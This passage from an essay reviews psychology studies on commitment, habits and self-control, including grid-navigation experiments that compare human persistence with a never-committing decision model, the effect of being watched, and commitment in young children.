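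The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. For example, suppose each extra point of self-control goes with 0.5 more points of habit strength, and each extra point of habit strength goes with 0.4 more completed assignments among students with equal self-control. The path through habits then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 extra assignments per point of self-control.

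This counts against a simple version of the compensation view, on which people adopt fixed ways of acting in proportion to their weaknesses. But people with good self-control may need habits less and still find them easier to build, because they find it easier to repeat something until it becomes automatic. The results also concern self-control, so they don't show whether a faster thinker would have more habits or fewer.

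The direction of causation is also uncertain, since someone may score highly on a self-control questionnaire because her habits keep her out of temptation. The Brief Self-Control Scale, a standard questionnaire, includes an item about having a hard time breaking bad habits, so some of its link with habits may come from that item.

*How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* (Conner, Wilding and colleagues, 2022) used this scale in a survey of 633 adults, who answered twice, three months apart, about eight behaviours, including exercising, flossing and avoiding alcohol. Habits again accounted for part of the link between self-control and later behaviour. But people with better self-control were also less governed by their habits and more likely to do what they had said they intended to. So they seem to have had more good habits while also being better able to override them.

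The paper's measure of habit was how often someone did something multiplied by how regularly they did it at the same time and place. This measure had a correlation of 0.84 with how often they had done it in the past, so it is hard to distinguish the claim that habits help people from the less interesting claim that people who exercised last year tend to exercise this year.

Other studies have mixed results. *Effortless inhibition*, an earlier paper about unhealthy snacks, also found that habits help explain the effect of self-control. In *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying*, an experiment where an app helped people form a new study habit, the benefit of self-control came entirely through the study habits people already had. But *Don’t Mind If I Do* suggests that people with good self-control may feel less reluctance to eat well and study. Someone who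 doesn't much mind studying doesn't need a habit or willpower to do it. This explanation didn't work for exercise, which self-control didn't predict in that study.

Randomly assigning some people to build a habit would give better evidence of its benefits. But to test the compensation view, researchers would also need to vary how hard it was to think through each decision and see whether the habit helped more when thinking was harder.

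### People compared with a model that never commits

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the closest human counterpart to the Tileworld experiments. Participants had to guide a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two equally good, equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. At each step, the character had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring square instead of going where the player sent it. The researchers ran the same task with a Markov decision process, which chose the best action afresh at every step, with a little random noise.

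Fifty people played ten rounds each. In the last round, instead of random drift, the program pushed the character one square the wrong way as soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. This left the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other one. Even so, 35 of the 50 people carried on to their original choice, while none of the 50 runs of the model did.

Persisting took them two extra steps. It didn't cost them any money, because everyone received the same bonus, but the instructions had led them to expect a bonus for playing efficiently.

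The compensation view can explain this if changing course takes mental effort. Players also persisted more often when they had taken longer to reveal a choice, which makes sense if a decision that took more thought is more worth keeping. But the map had no obstacles, so players should have easily seen that the other restaurant was closer and how to reach it.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of the effort involved. Twenty people collected dots, with two on the screen at a time. Whenever they collected one, a new one appeared somewhere else. When both dots were equally far away, people slightly preferred the one that had been there longer, as if they had already planned to collect it next. They took 353 milliseconds to start moving towards an old dot and 405 to start towards a new one. The difference of about 50 milliseconds is probably less than the time it takes to press a key twice,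 so on this measure the players in the first experiment didn't save enough thought to justify two extra steps. (Reaction times may not capture all the effort, and some players may not have noticed that their restaurant was now farther away.)

People also gave up options when it gained them nothing. In another experiment, players reached a crossroads with two equally short paths. One led efficiently to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within easy reach. The two paths were equally good under the model. Among 20 people, those who reached the crossroads after four steps took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time.

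Cheng and colleagues repeated this online and found a weaker version of the same preference. People took that path 64% of the time when the crossroads came after four steps, but only 34% of the time when it came at the start. They seem to have kept their options open until they had decided, and then closed them. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both options open, neither preference appeared.

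People may have closed off an option because thinking about one restaurant takes less effort than thinking about two. But the researchers point out that this would be a reason to do it at the first opportunity, when it would save the most thinking. They also note that working out which path keeps both restaurants within reach takes some thought. A defender of the compensation view could reply that at the start people would have had to choose a restaurant before they could sensibly rule one out, and that putting off the choice was easier.

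### Being watched

Cheng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people act in ways that make their intentions easy to read. They tested this with a computer model that estimates a player's destination from her moves. At the crossroads, it identified people's destinations sooner than those of the model that never commits. People were playing alone, so nobody needed to read their intentions. The researchers think people may have learned to be predictable when cooperating with others and kept the habit when acting alone.

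In a follow-up experiment, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people's presence makes a difference. For *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, they repeated the game with the misleading drift in four settings, with 50 people in each.

| Setting | Kept to their original restaurant | Average extra steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% | 1.24 |
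| Someone else reading a book in the room | 86% | 1.88 |
| A computer agent on the same board, which players took to be a person | 88% | 1.88 |
| Another person on the same board | 92% | 2.48 |

People persisted more when someone else sat reading in the room. The map was no harder to navigate then, so the effort of planning a new route can't by itself explain the difference. In the first nine rounds, people with someone reading in the room played about as efficiently as people alone (0.53 extra steps against 0.51), which makes it less likely that the other person distracted them and left them with less attention for replanning.

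These results fit the idea that commitment has a social function, but they don't show that it benefited the players. The person reading couldn't help or hinder them, so commitment only made their routes longer. They may have been following a habit that helps them elsewhere, or trying not to look indecisive. At most, the results support a historical claim about why people developed the habit. They don't show whether an agent with unlimited reasoning would gain from it.

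The rounds with two players on the board are more relevant to the strategic view. The researchers told participants that the other player's moves wouldn't affect them and that both could go to the same restaurant. Yet people chose a different restaurant from the computer agent in 70% of rounds, and the agent didn't respond to their moves. They did this mainly when the agent showed where it was going before they did or at the same time. In the 29 rounds where the person showed their choice first, there was no clear sign that they avoided the agent's restaurant.

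So the agent got its choice of restaurant by committing visibly, much as Schelling's theory would predict for a game with something to win. This game had nothing to win, and people gave way out of something more like politeness. But if they give way to a visible commitment even when they don't need to, it is reasonable to expect them to do so when a conflict would leave them worse off.

### Ability and age

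There is very little direct evidence about reasoning ability. A good test would compare people who have the same self-control but different scores on a reasoning test, and measure both how often they choose a binding device and how much it helps them. Measuring only how often they choose one wouldn't be enough, because many people in the gym experiment signed contracts they had no clear use for.

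Children provide a rough substitute, because their abilities change quickly with age. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues studied 50 Chinese children aged five and six. Like adults, the six-year-olds stuck to a future goal even when a better opportunity came up, but the five-year-olds didn't. Children who controlled their attention better were also more committed.

A simple compensation view would predict that younger children stick to plans more than older ones, not less, because they find planning harder and so have more to gain. But keeping a plan in mind takes attention, and five-year-olds may be unable to do it even if it would help them. Attention is also closer to self-control than to computing power, and five- and six-year-olds differ in many other ways.

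The age at which children become committed may also depend on the task. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, which Cheng and colleagues cite, children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Like adults, they tended to stay with the deed they had chosen even after it became harder than the other.
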